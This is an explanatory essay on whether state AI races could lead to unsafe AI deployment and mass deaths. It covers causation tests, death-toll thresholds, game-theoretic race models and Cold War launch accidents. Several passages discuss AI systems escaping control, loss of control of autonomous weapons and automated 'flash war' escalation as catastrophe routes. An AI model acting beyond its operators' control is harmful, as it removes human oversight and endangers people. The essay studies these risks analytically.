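# Competition between states, unsafe AI deployment and how many people could die

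## What an AI race between states is and how its deaths would be counted

In an AI race between states, governments speed up the development or use of artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will gain an advantage first. The United States and China are the usual example, but a race could involve more countries, and civilian systems as well as weapons. People who worry about such a race argue that rivalry would push states to use AI systems before anyone had shown them to be safe, and that the resulting incidents could kill between tens of thousands and a million people.

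The claim is a chain of four links, and it needs all of them:

1. States see a decisive advantage in having some AI capability first.
2. To get it, they shorten testing or widen the system's use.
3. A system fails, or somebody misuses it.
4. People die in large numbers.

The chain can break at any point. A government that wants to be first may get there by spending more, without cutting its testing. A rushed system may work, or it may fail and cost only money. The probability of the whole chain is the product of each link's probability given the links before it, so the chain can be unlikely even when each link looks likely. If each of the four links has a 60% probability, the probability of the whole chain is about 13%.

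AI systems can also fail without a race, so only the additional deaths a race causes should be attributed to it. Suppose a military system had a 1% yearly chance of a deadly failure if its owner took time over it and a 3% chance if its owner hurried to keep up with a rival. The race would then account for two thirds of the expected failures, and attributing all of them to it would overstate its effect by half.

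*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources of AI disaster into malicious use, accidents in organisations, AI systems that escape control, and races, which it classes as a structural cause. Its category of races includes those between companies, which the claim about states leaves out. The term "structural" is useful because a race causes deaths indirectly, by making the other kinds of disaster more likely.

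### Two states and an early-warning system

In a hypothetical race, two nuclear-armed neighbours, Blue and Orange, watch each other with radar and satellites. In each country, a team of officers needs about eight minutes to decide whether an alert is real. Blue is building an AI system that combines the sensor data and judges whether an alert is real in one minute. Blue's rules require two years of trials. During the second year, the system must run silently alongside the officers so that engineers can compare its results with their decisions. Fourteen months into the trials, Blue's spies report that Orange will switch on a similar system in the spring. Blue's government cancels the remaining ten months and puts the system into service.

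This is irresponsible deployment, which means putting an AI system to use before it passes the safety checks its deployer would require if there were no rival. Because the standard is Blue's own, a state that never tests anything carefully cannot fall short of it, and a system that meets it in full may still fail. But it isolates the effect of rivalry, which a general standard of "safe enough" would not, and it suggests what evidence to look for, such as a waived requirement or a shortened trial.

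Blue wants a first-mover advantage, a benefit that goes to whoever fields a capability first and shrinks once others catch up. For some months, Blue's leaders would have seven more minutes to think than Orange's. Whether they believe in the advantage matters more than whether it is real. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) starts its survey of 111 US practitioners from the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that many conflicts grow out of how leaders perceive a rival rather than out of a real clash of interests.

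Jervis also wrote the classic analysis of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe, so both arm. Blue only wants to avoid a surprise, but Orange's generals notice that a country able to judge an alert in one minute can also launch in two. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether states can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. With AI, states often cannot tell them apart. Orange cannot inspect Blue's software, and code that recognises incoming missiles may also help Blue time its own launch.

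Suppose Orange learns of the cancelled trials and cuts its own planned trials from eighteen months to nine. Blue hears of this and skips trials altogether for its next software version. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals take turns lowering safety because each thinks the others might. Neither state ends up ahead, and both depend on systems they would have rejected without the competition.

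Leaders can take this risk knowingly. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine commanders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, which could cause human extinction, and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may accept the 10%. The argument depends heavily on the 99%, however. If holding back meant a 5% chance of defeat, the same reasoning would favour waiting. The 10% also covers only one side's gamble. If Blue and Orange each take it independently, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 19%. Researchers use formal race models to work out when such trade-offs lead to recklessness.

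Specialists fear something close to the early-warning example. Of the 42 practitioners who answered Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' questions on nuclear weapons, 62% put erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted warning among their top three risks. The same share chose automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgment) under time pressure. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and all the respondents were based in the United States, so the figures indicate what worries people in the field but can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen.

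### Ways to deploy too early

A state can deploy an unsafe system by cutting trials short, but also by using a system that passed every trial in conditions the trials never covered. Blue tests its system in peacetime, against the missiles Orange has now. In a crisis, Orange scatters its launchers and jams Blue's radar, so the system has to process patterns that its builders never collected. This problem can't be fully solved for nuclear attacks, because nobody has recordings of a real one.

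Or Blue could test the system at length, in the right conditions, and then give it too much authority. It might connect the warning software to its bomber bases, so that an alert sends aircraft up without an officer's approval. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. Its deployment context is its intended use and the environment it works in. Its affordances are the means it has of affecting the world, and its permissions are what its operators authorise it to do with them. They recommend cutting permissions to the minimum the task requires. Blue's system only needs to read sensors and alert officers, so it should not be able to launch aircraft.

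Giving AI systems too much authority is most dangerous when both sides do it. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes, though the market soon recovered. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a similar "flash war", in which automated defences react to each other's errors faster than people can intervene. A government could complete every test it had promised and still create this danger.

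### When a death counts as AI-caused

*Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND report on US law, treats factual causation, proximate cause and misuse by third parties as separate questions. Factual causation usually depends on a "but for" test of whether the people would have died without the AI system. Proximate cause is narrower and depends on whether the harm was foreseeable enough, and close enough to someone's conduct, for the law to hold that person responsible. Someone else's free choice can break the connection between the conduct and the harm, so conduct can be a factual cause of a death without being its proximate cause.

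A human might act on a false alarm. Blue's AI warning system reports a dozen missiles, the duty officer has three minutes and passes the warning up, Blue launches, and Orange retaliates. If the older equipment would have shown no missiles, the deaths pass the but-for test. But older equipment has faults too. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system, which involved no AI, malfunctioned and reported several American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. So the right comparison is with the system Blue would otherwise have used, including its faults. Proximate cause depends on the Blue officer's decision. He chose to pass the warning up, but warning systems are meant to prompt that choice, and his mistake was foreseeable. The AI system's error is therefore probably still a proximate cause of the deaths, unless he ignored a rule to check a second sensor.

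The next case is an AI-assisted strike on a wrong target. A targeting program marks a building as a command post, an analyst approves the strike after a glance, and the building turns out to be a shelter. Proximate cause is fairly easy to show, because misidentification is the hazard that makes such programs risky. The but-for test is harder, because human analysts also choose wrong buildings and might have chosen this one. The answer can also change with the number of strikes. An army that makes 10 strikes a day and errs in 10% of them hits one wrong target daily. With AI it might make 100 strikes a day and err in only 5%, so it would hit five wrong targets daily, four more than before, even though each strike is more likely to be accurate.

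Proximate cause is doubtful when attackers use a pathogen designed with AI help. A court may find that their deliberate crime breaks the causal link between the AI's developer and the deaths, unless the developer should have foreseen it. The result of the but-for test depends on who the attackers are and which step the AI helped with. Trained virologists in a state programme might have managed without AI, while amateurs might not. One of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents considered designing a pathogen much less important than being able to grow, store and spread it. If that is right, AI that helped only with design may not have been a but-for cause of the deaths.

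The but-for test is the better fit for counting deaths, as opposed to assigning blame. Since we can rarely be certain what would have happened otherwise, the test should count a death as AI-caused if it would have been very unlikely without the AI system's involvement. Studies word the test differently, and even careful forecasters have trouble deciding what counts as AI-caused. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chances of various disasters by cause, and one comment beside the estimates expresses uncertainty about whether AI-caused wars belong in the AI row. The problem will grow as armies and hospitals use AI more widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, some participants argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

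Deaths also need to be separated by intent. In an accident, the system does something nobody in charge of it wanted, while in misuse it helps a person who intends harm. Deaths of both kinds count towards the claim, though a race contributes to misuse less directly, for instance when a hurried government leaves a dangerous model poorly guarded. Intended military killing does not count. If a drone kills the soldiers its operators sent it to kill, those deaths may well pass the but-for test, but nothing has failed. If such deaths counted, any large war fought with AI-guided weapons would be enough to confirm the claim. The distinction also matters for policy. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy: "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

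### The bands of death tolls

An incident is one event, or a linked series of events within about a year, in which AI causes harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, uses a similar but looser window in a model bill on liability for AI disasters. The bill can count harm per event or as the running total from one developer's models over any twelve months, whether or not the events are linked. There is no settled international practice to follow. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond national handling. If a false alarm started a four-year war, a one-year limit might exclude most of the deaths.

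Five bands mark the death tolls relevant to the claim on a scale, with gaps between the bands. Several studies set thresholds on the same scale. In one, by the research group MIT FutureTech, experts judged the severity of 24 AI risks on five levels.

| Band | Deaths | Thresholds in or near the band |
|---|---|---|
| Tens | 10 to 99 | "Major harm event": 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute). "Catastrophic harm" begins just above the band, at 100 deaths (Future of Life Institute) |
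| Thousands | 1,000 to 9,999 | Inside the "severe" level (MIT FutureTech) |
| Tens of thousands | 10,000 to 99,999 | Bottom of the claimed range; still "severe" |
| A million | about 1 million | Top of the claimed range; "catastrophic" begins above it (MIT FutureTech) |
| A tenth of humanity | over 800 million | "Catastrophe", counted over five years (Forecasting Research Institute) |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe at 10 million deaths, between the last two bands. "Catastrophe" can therefore mean anything from a hundred deaths to 800 million, and a probability of catastrophe can't be interpreted without knowing the threshold. The claimed range, from 10,000 to a million deaths, spans a factor of 100, but the top band, at a tenth of humanity, is more than 800 times the upper end of that range.

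Some of these thresholds can be met without any deaths. The MIT experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, and financial losses of $100 billion are enough for "catastrophic". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave inequality and unemployment a more than 10% likelihood of catastrophic harm even with practical safeguards, which does not mean a 10% chance of a million deaths.

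### Size and likelihood

The claim that an event "could kill a million people" describes its size and can be true whether its probability is one in two or one in a million. Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard they are to stop, but decline to estimate how likely they are. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose first inventing and refining scenarios, then estimating the likelihood and damage of each.

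The chance of reaching a death threshold can only fall as the threshold rises, since any event that kills a million people also kills fifty. The drop can be steep. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm event, as the table defines it, by the end of 2050. The median chance given for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

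One way to combine size and likelihood is to calculate expected deaths by multiplying each possible toll by its probability and adding up the results. A 10% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of a million both come to 1,000 expected deaths, although they describe very different dangers. The expected toll can also differ from the most likely one. Suppose that a serious incident, once begun, has a 90% chance of killing 100 people, a 9% chance of killing 10,000 and a 1% chance of killing a million. The expected toll is about 11,000, but more than 90% of those expected deaths come from the 1% chance of a million. The figure therefore doesn't mean that such an incident is likely to kill tens of thousands of people.

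## Models of why rivals cut safety

A government may prefer a shared risk of ruin to losing to its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine commanders who reason this way, accepting a 10% chance of extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a future race could likewise tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Even if both governments are intelligent and well informed, each does what is best for itself and both end up in more danger than if neither had.

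Suppose commanders can deploy an unsafe AI that has a 90% chance of winning the war and a 10% chance of causing extinction. If they hold back, they have a 1% chance of winning and a 99% chance of losing. If they value victory at 1 and extinction at 0, deploying the AI is worth 0.9. Holding back is worth more only if they consider losing the war at least about 90% as good as winning it. Few governments feel that way about a major war, so most would gamble.

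Much of the disagreement between formal models of AI races comes down to this comparison between defeat and ruin.

### A leader, a laggard and a known gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams, which could be states or companies, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

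Only the winner's safety level, s, matters. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose Blue and Orange know each other's capabilities, and Blue leads by Δ. Blue's safety level then follows in four steps:

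1. Blue chooses safety s. To overtake, Orange must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. If Orange overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to Orange.
3. If Orange lets Blue win, Blue's AI works with probability s and Orange values that success at 1 − e, so conceding is worth s(1 − e).
4. Orange concedes as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

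Blue, the leader, wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If Blue has a lead of 0.3 and enmity is 1, its safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, Blue's safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, Blue can take every precaution and still win, so the risk is zero.

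When neither state has a lead, however, safety is zero and disaster is certain at any enmity above zero. It is hard to believe that two evenly matched states that mildly dislike each other would be sure to destroy themselves. The result depends on the assumption that even the smallest advantage decides the race.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance sets each team's capability, anywhere between zero and some maximum. A higher maximum makes skill more important than corner-cutting. At enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

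| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only make its victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

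More teams usually mean more risk, partly because the leader's margin over its nearest rival shrinks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, since a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat four others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) supports the usual pattern among companies, as its model implies that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

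Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that whether rivals should keep their progress secret depends on how much luck the race involves. In their model, the weaker state sometimes wins. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose capability minus safety is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.3, that probability is 57% if m is 1 and 95% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, their model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader always wins.

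Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Publishing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. They expect decisiveness to be low in early research and high near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done. Openness would therefore reduce the risk early in a race but could increase it near the end. Exaggerating how fast and certain progress will be could also do harm, by convincing governments that cutting safety would help them more than it would.

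In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of two firms, secrecy about capabilities also makes it harder for the rivals to keep to a slower pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises this model.

### When safer technology raises the total risk

A government can also wait to deploy a technology until it understands it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many rounds in which two states may gain knowledge after each round. At the first of three levels of knowledge, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At the second, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third, it can deploy the technology without any risk of disaster. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

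Making the most powerful version safer has two opposite effects. Each use is less likely to end in disaster, but states become more willing to use it. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. The total risk of disaster over the whole race works out as follows:

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk |
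|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful version | about 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most powerful version from the start | about 17% |

Cutting the risk per use from 21% to 16% would roughly quadruple the total risk. Once both states are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the total. When several equilibria are possible, these results refer to the safest one, so the rise in risk doesn't come from picking a worse one. At higher enmity, states are already willing to deploy riskier versions, so a safety improvement is less likely to backfire.

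In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when capabilities are known and the gap between them is small. Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can be safer than one with a frustrated laggard, meaning a state that hates to lose and whose inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. Such a state risks using the technology it has. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more careful. But if enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology has almost no chance of winning, the laggard waits while it is behind, and catching up raises the risk. The models differ because Stafford and colleagues assume that a state learns something about safety as it catches up, while Armstrong and colleagues treat capability and safety as unrelated.

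The leader in a race may benefit from helping a laggard. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides prefer keeping the pact to breaking it, so nobody has to enforce it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would keep racing even if it knew that its rival would stop. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, a state would stop if it trusted its rival to stop too. The name comes from an example in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each hunts the stag only if it trusts the other to do the same.

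*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) uses one model to describe both games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose careful or fast development. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, but a careful country racing a fast one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country chooses fast development, both suffer shared expected damage, c, from misuse, loss of control or war.

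Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. If Blue is fast and Orange is careful, Blue can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, minus the shared cost. Blue's payoffs are:

| Blue | Orange | If the shared cost is 1 | If the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | Careful | 7 | 5 |
| Careful | Fast | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | Fast | 5 | 3 |

With a shared cost of 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Blue does better by choosing fast development whether Orange is careful (7 instead of 6) or fast (5 instead of 3). The same is true for Orange, so both choose fast development and get 5 each, when both could have had 6 by being careful. With a cost of 3, it is a stag hunt, because Blue now does better by being careful if Orange is careful (6 instead of 5). The game changes at a cost of 2. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag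 hunt when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c.

If Orange is fast, however, Blue should be fast too, no matter how much harm a catastrophe would do, because Blue faces that harm either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this reasoning central to its argument that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe won't restrain a race. The catastrophe would hit everyone, so it cancels out of each side's decision, leaving only the fear that the other will get there first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, that is true only once Blue expects Orange to race. While Orange is still careful, Blue's haste would create a new danger, and Blue has good reason to take that into account.

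So Blue's decision depends on what it believes about Orange. In the example, Blue does better by being careful if the probability that Orange will be careful is above 2/c. If the loss c is 3, Blue needs to be about 67% confident in Orange, but if c is 10, it needs only 20%. Greater danger reduces the trust needed for cooperation, though some is always needed.

Whether the two governments race also depends on what Orange believes about the catastrophe. If Blue puts the harm at 3 and Orange puts it at 1, Orange will be fast whatever Blue does. If Blue understands this, it will be fast as well, so both governments race even though only one dismisses the danger.

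The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, from August 2026, calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to become a stag hunt. It sets the value of nobody building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) at zero. If W is the value of winning safely and D is the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of that escape exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if D is nine times W, and 50% if the two are equal. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, even though it is the reason people usually give for racing. It does affect how much trust each side needs, because a state that pauses alone loses the race.

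Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because any country could break out of it and one that fell a few months behind might never catch up. In a stag hunt, this is an objection about trust and verification. It doesn't show that either country would want to break an agreement it knew the other was keeping.

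Cooperation is also harder when both countries think AGI is near. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each and smaller benefits from ordinary AI in the meantime. Even the prisoner's dilemma in the table (the version with a cost of 1) can then support cooperation, if careful development brings more of these smaller benefits than racing against a careful rival. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an advantage of just over 0.11 per round is enough. If the chance is 50%, the advantage must exceed 1.

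### When self-interest favours a pause

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive can also be reasons to avoid it. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If so, they argue, a race would increase the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which has the structure of a stag hunt.

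In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a pause is in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing carries no risk, but if a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to everyone. In a winner-takes-all race, W is 1, so defeat without a catastrophe is worth 0. If C is 2, catastrophe is then twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

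Each state has two thresholds. Let r be the 15% risk, σ a measure of uncertainty about the race (the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness), and L the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. As before, e is the constant 2.718.

- If its rival pauses, the state should pause when C is at least (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))L − 1.
- If its rival races, the state should still pause when C is at least ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)L − 1.

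For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, the formulas give about 1.6 (6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1) and about 8.9 (5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1). Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The table gives the values of C that produce each world when the states are evenly matched and when one has a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

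| World | Stable outcome | C if the states are equal | C if one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In Subversion, a leading country's example doesn't persuade its rival to pause. The leader has enough of an advantage to pause even if the laggard races, but the laggard sees the pause as its chance to win. Safe Harmony is the opposite of what *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts. The risk of catastrophe affects the choice between pausing and racing here because a state that pauses may still win, and the world is safe if it does. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, one fast country is enough to put everyone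 at risk, whoever finishes first.

Greater uncertainty helps because neither side can be confident that it would gain by racing. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 to about 0.8 and from 8.9 to about 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage also lowers them.

Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' than they suggest when they present their large cost of catastrophe as a departure. If victory is rescaled to 1 and catastrophe to 0, enmity equals W/(1 + C), so in a winner-takes-all race a C of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.38 and a C of 8.9 to about 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues had already found that a state with a lead of 0.3 takes no risks at enmity 0.3 or below. People who believe a race must end in disaster and those who believe self-interest could stop it may agree on the mathematics but disagree about how much worse extinction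 is than losing to the other side.

Other recent work also suggests that enough shared danger can end a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals race perpetually when risk is low but not when it is high. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In practice, a government's choice depends on how large it thinks C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't measure C. A government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still consider defeat the greater danger. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a pause.

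### One winner, slow safety and united governments

Most of these models end when one side builds the decisive system, which may be reasonable for superintelligence. Blue's and Orange's early-warning systems, however, would run at the same time for years, and either could fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's precautions also count. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the overall risk, so both take fewer precautions. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, safety falls to 55% of its level when only the winner's precautions count.

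When rivals are choosing whether to race at all, a second dangerous system can instead favour pausing. In a comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, its author points out that if the loser's AI could also cause doom and the risk was high enough, pausing might become each side's best choice whatever the other did.

The models also assume that safety slows development, and the size of the slowdown is mostly guesswork. Roussel and colleagues use the same number for the risk a state takes and the speed it gains. Lowering the risk of racing from 15% to 5% therefore also shrinks the head start, and for equal states the lower threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.9 while the upper one falls from 8.9 to about 5.2. But some testing makes a system more useful, since an early-warning system that keeps raising false alarms is no advantage to the army that owns it. Abraham and colleagues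 also mention that hasty development might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows it down. If this made the careful country more likely to finish first, both countries would choose to be careful and there would be no dilemma.

A government also doesn't act as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues give the example of a US ruling party that has to win an election every four years, which may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Leaders may also value the outcomes differently from the people they represent. One reader of the August 2026 essay suggested that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might accept a high risk of doom for a chance at a much longer life. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a state that is less concerned about disaster will cut more corners, and that a more careful rival then lowers its own safety rather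 than making up the difference.

In these models, rivals cut safety under conditions such as high enmity, a decisive race or a belief that a catastrophe would do little harm. The models can't be used to estimate how often disasters would happen, because nobody has measured enmity or capability on the scales they use. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk and a lead of 0.03 means a 97% risk, and nobody can tell which lead describes the United States and China. The 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model is also an input, which they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Separate evidence comes from how people behave when they play such games and from what states did in past rivalries.

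The models also don't estimate death tolls. They treat a disaster as a single payoff, and most of their builders have extinction or something close to it in mind. The incentives may differ for incidents that kill between tens of thousands and a million people. Many governments would probably consider losing a major war worse than an accident that killed 100,000 people, particularly if many of the dead were foreigners. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity would be above 1, a case they leave out. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, the shared cost would be small and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. Stafford and colleagues found that states still cut corners when an accident would harm only the state that caused it. The argument that self-interest can stop a race is therefore strongest for extinction and much weaker for these smaller disasters, unless leaders expect them to grow into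 something worse.

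## What past rivalries between states did to safety

If rivalry makes states careless, the Cold War should provide evidence of it. A past accident supports the claim about AI if a state skipped a precaution because of a rival and very many people died as a result. Few accidents meet even the first condition.

### Two rushed launches

In 1960 the Soviet Union was developing the R-16, an intercontinental missile, in response to the American Atlas. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, engineers were aiming for a first launch in July 1961, but Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

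RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* describes what happened next. On 23 October the launch crew fuelled the missile and found a leak. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of membranes, after which the missile could stay fuelled for only two days. The head of the test range later claimed that his team had proposed draining it and that his superiors refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that nobody would get such a chance in a nuclear war. The next day he took at least two calls from the Kremlin about the delay and sat less than 20 metres from the missile. About 250 people were nearby when someone reset a switch while the onboard batteries were live, and the second-stage engine fired into the full tank beneath it.

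An official list from that week records 74 deaths. Another 16 people died of their injuries and searchers found two more bodies, which brings RussianSpaceWeb's total to 92. Other official counts range from 54 to 126, and the Russian space agency has said as many as 150 people may have died.

Rivalry explains why the Soviet Union wanted the R-16 missile and probably why the Kremlin kept calling, but the deadline came from an anniversary and a commander's ambition. Most of the deaths resulted from a separate decision to let people stand beside a fuelled missile. If the crew had been in bunkers, the same fault would have destroyed only the rocket and the launch pad. Despite the disaster, the R-16 flew successfully in February 1961, five months before the original target.

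Soyuz 1 is a better match for irresponsible deployment. In April 1967 the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in a new type of spacecraft that had never completed a fully successful automated flight, although such a flight was a basic requirement at the time. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes the three earlier attempts: one craft blew up before re-entry, one never left the ground and one came back with a hole in its base. During Komarov's return, the main parachute jammed in its container. The official investigation found that cabin pressure had squeezed the container out of shape. The hole in the earlier craft had equalised the pressure and hidden this fault. If the investigators were right, the successful test flight that the programme skipped could well have exposed it.

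The Space Review attributes the early launch of Soyuz 1 to a gap of nearly two years in Soviet crewed flights, approaching anniversaries and a system that overruled dissenters. At least three officials objected, though none suspected the parachute. The gap mattered because NASA had taken the lead, leaving the Soviet Union behind but still able to win, like the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. But Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* reports that Komarov himself had been pressing for crewed flights as soon as possible. NASA also had a fatal accident while it was ahead, when a fire on the launch pad killed three Apollo astronauts that January.

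Soyuz 1 killed one person. The mission could have killed four, because the plan was to launch a second craft with three cosmonauts, and The Space Review concludes that that craft's parachute would almost certainly have failed too.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study military AI as a source of global catastrophe, expect that prominent accidents with early systems could slow its adoption. The Soviet response to accidents in its space and missile programs was mixed. No cosmonaut flew for eighteen months after Komarov's death, but the commission investigating the R-16 explosion wanted launches to resume within weeks.

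### Anthrax from a weapons laboratory

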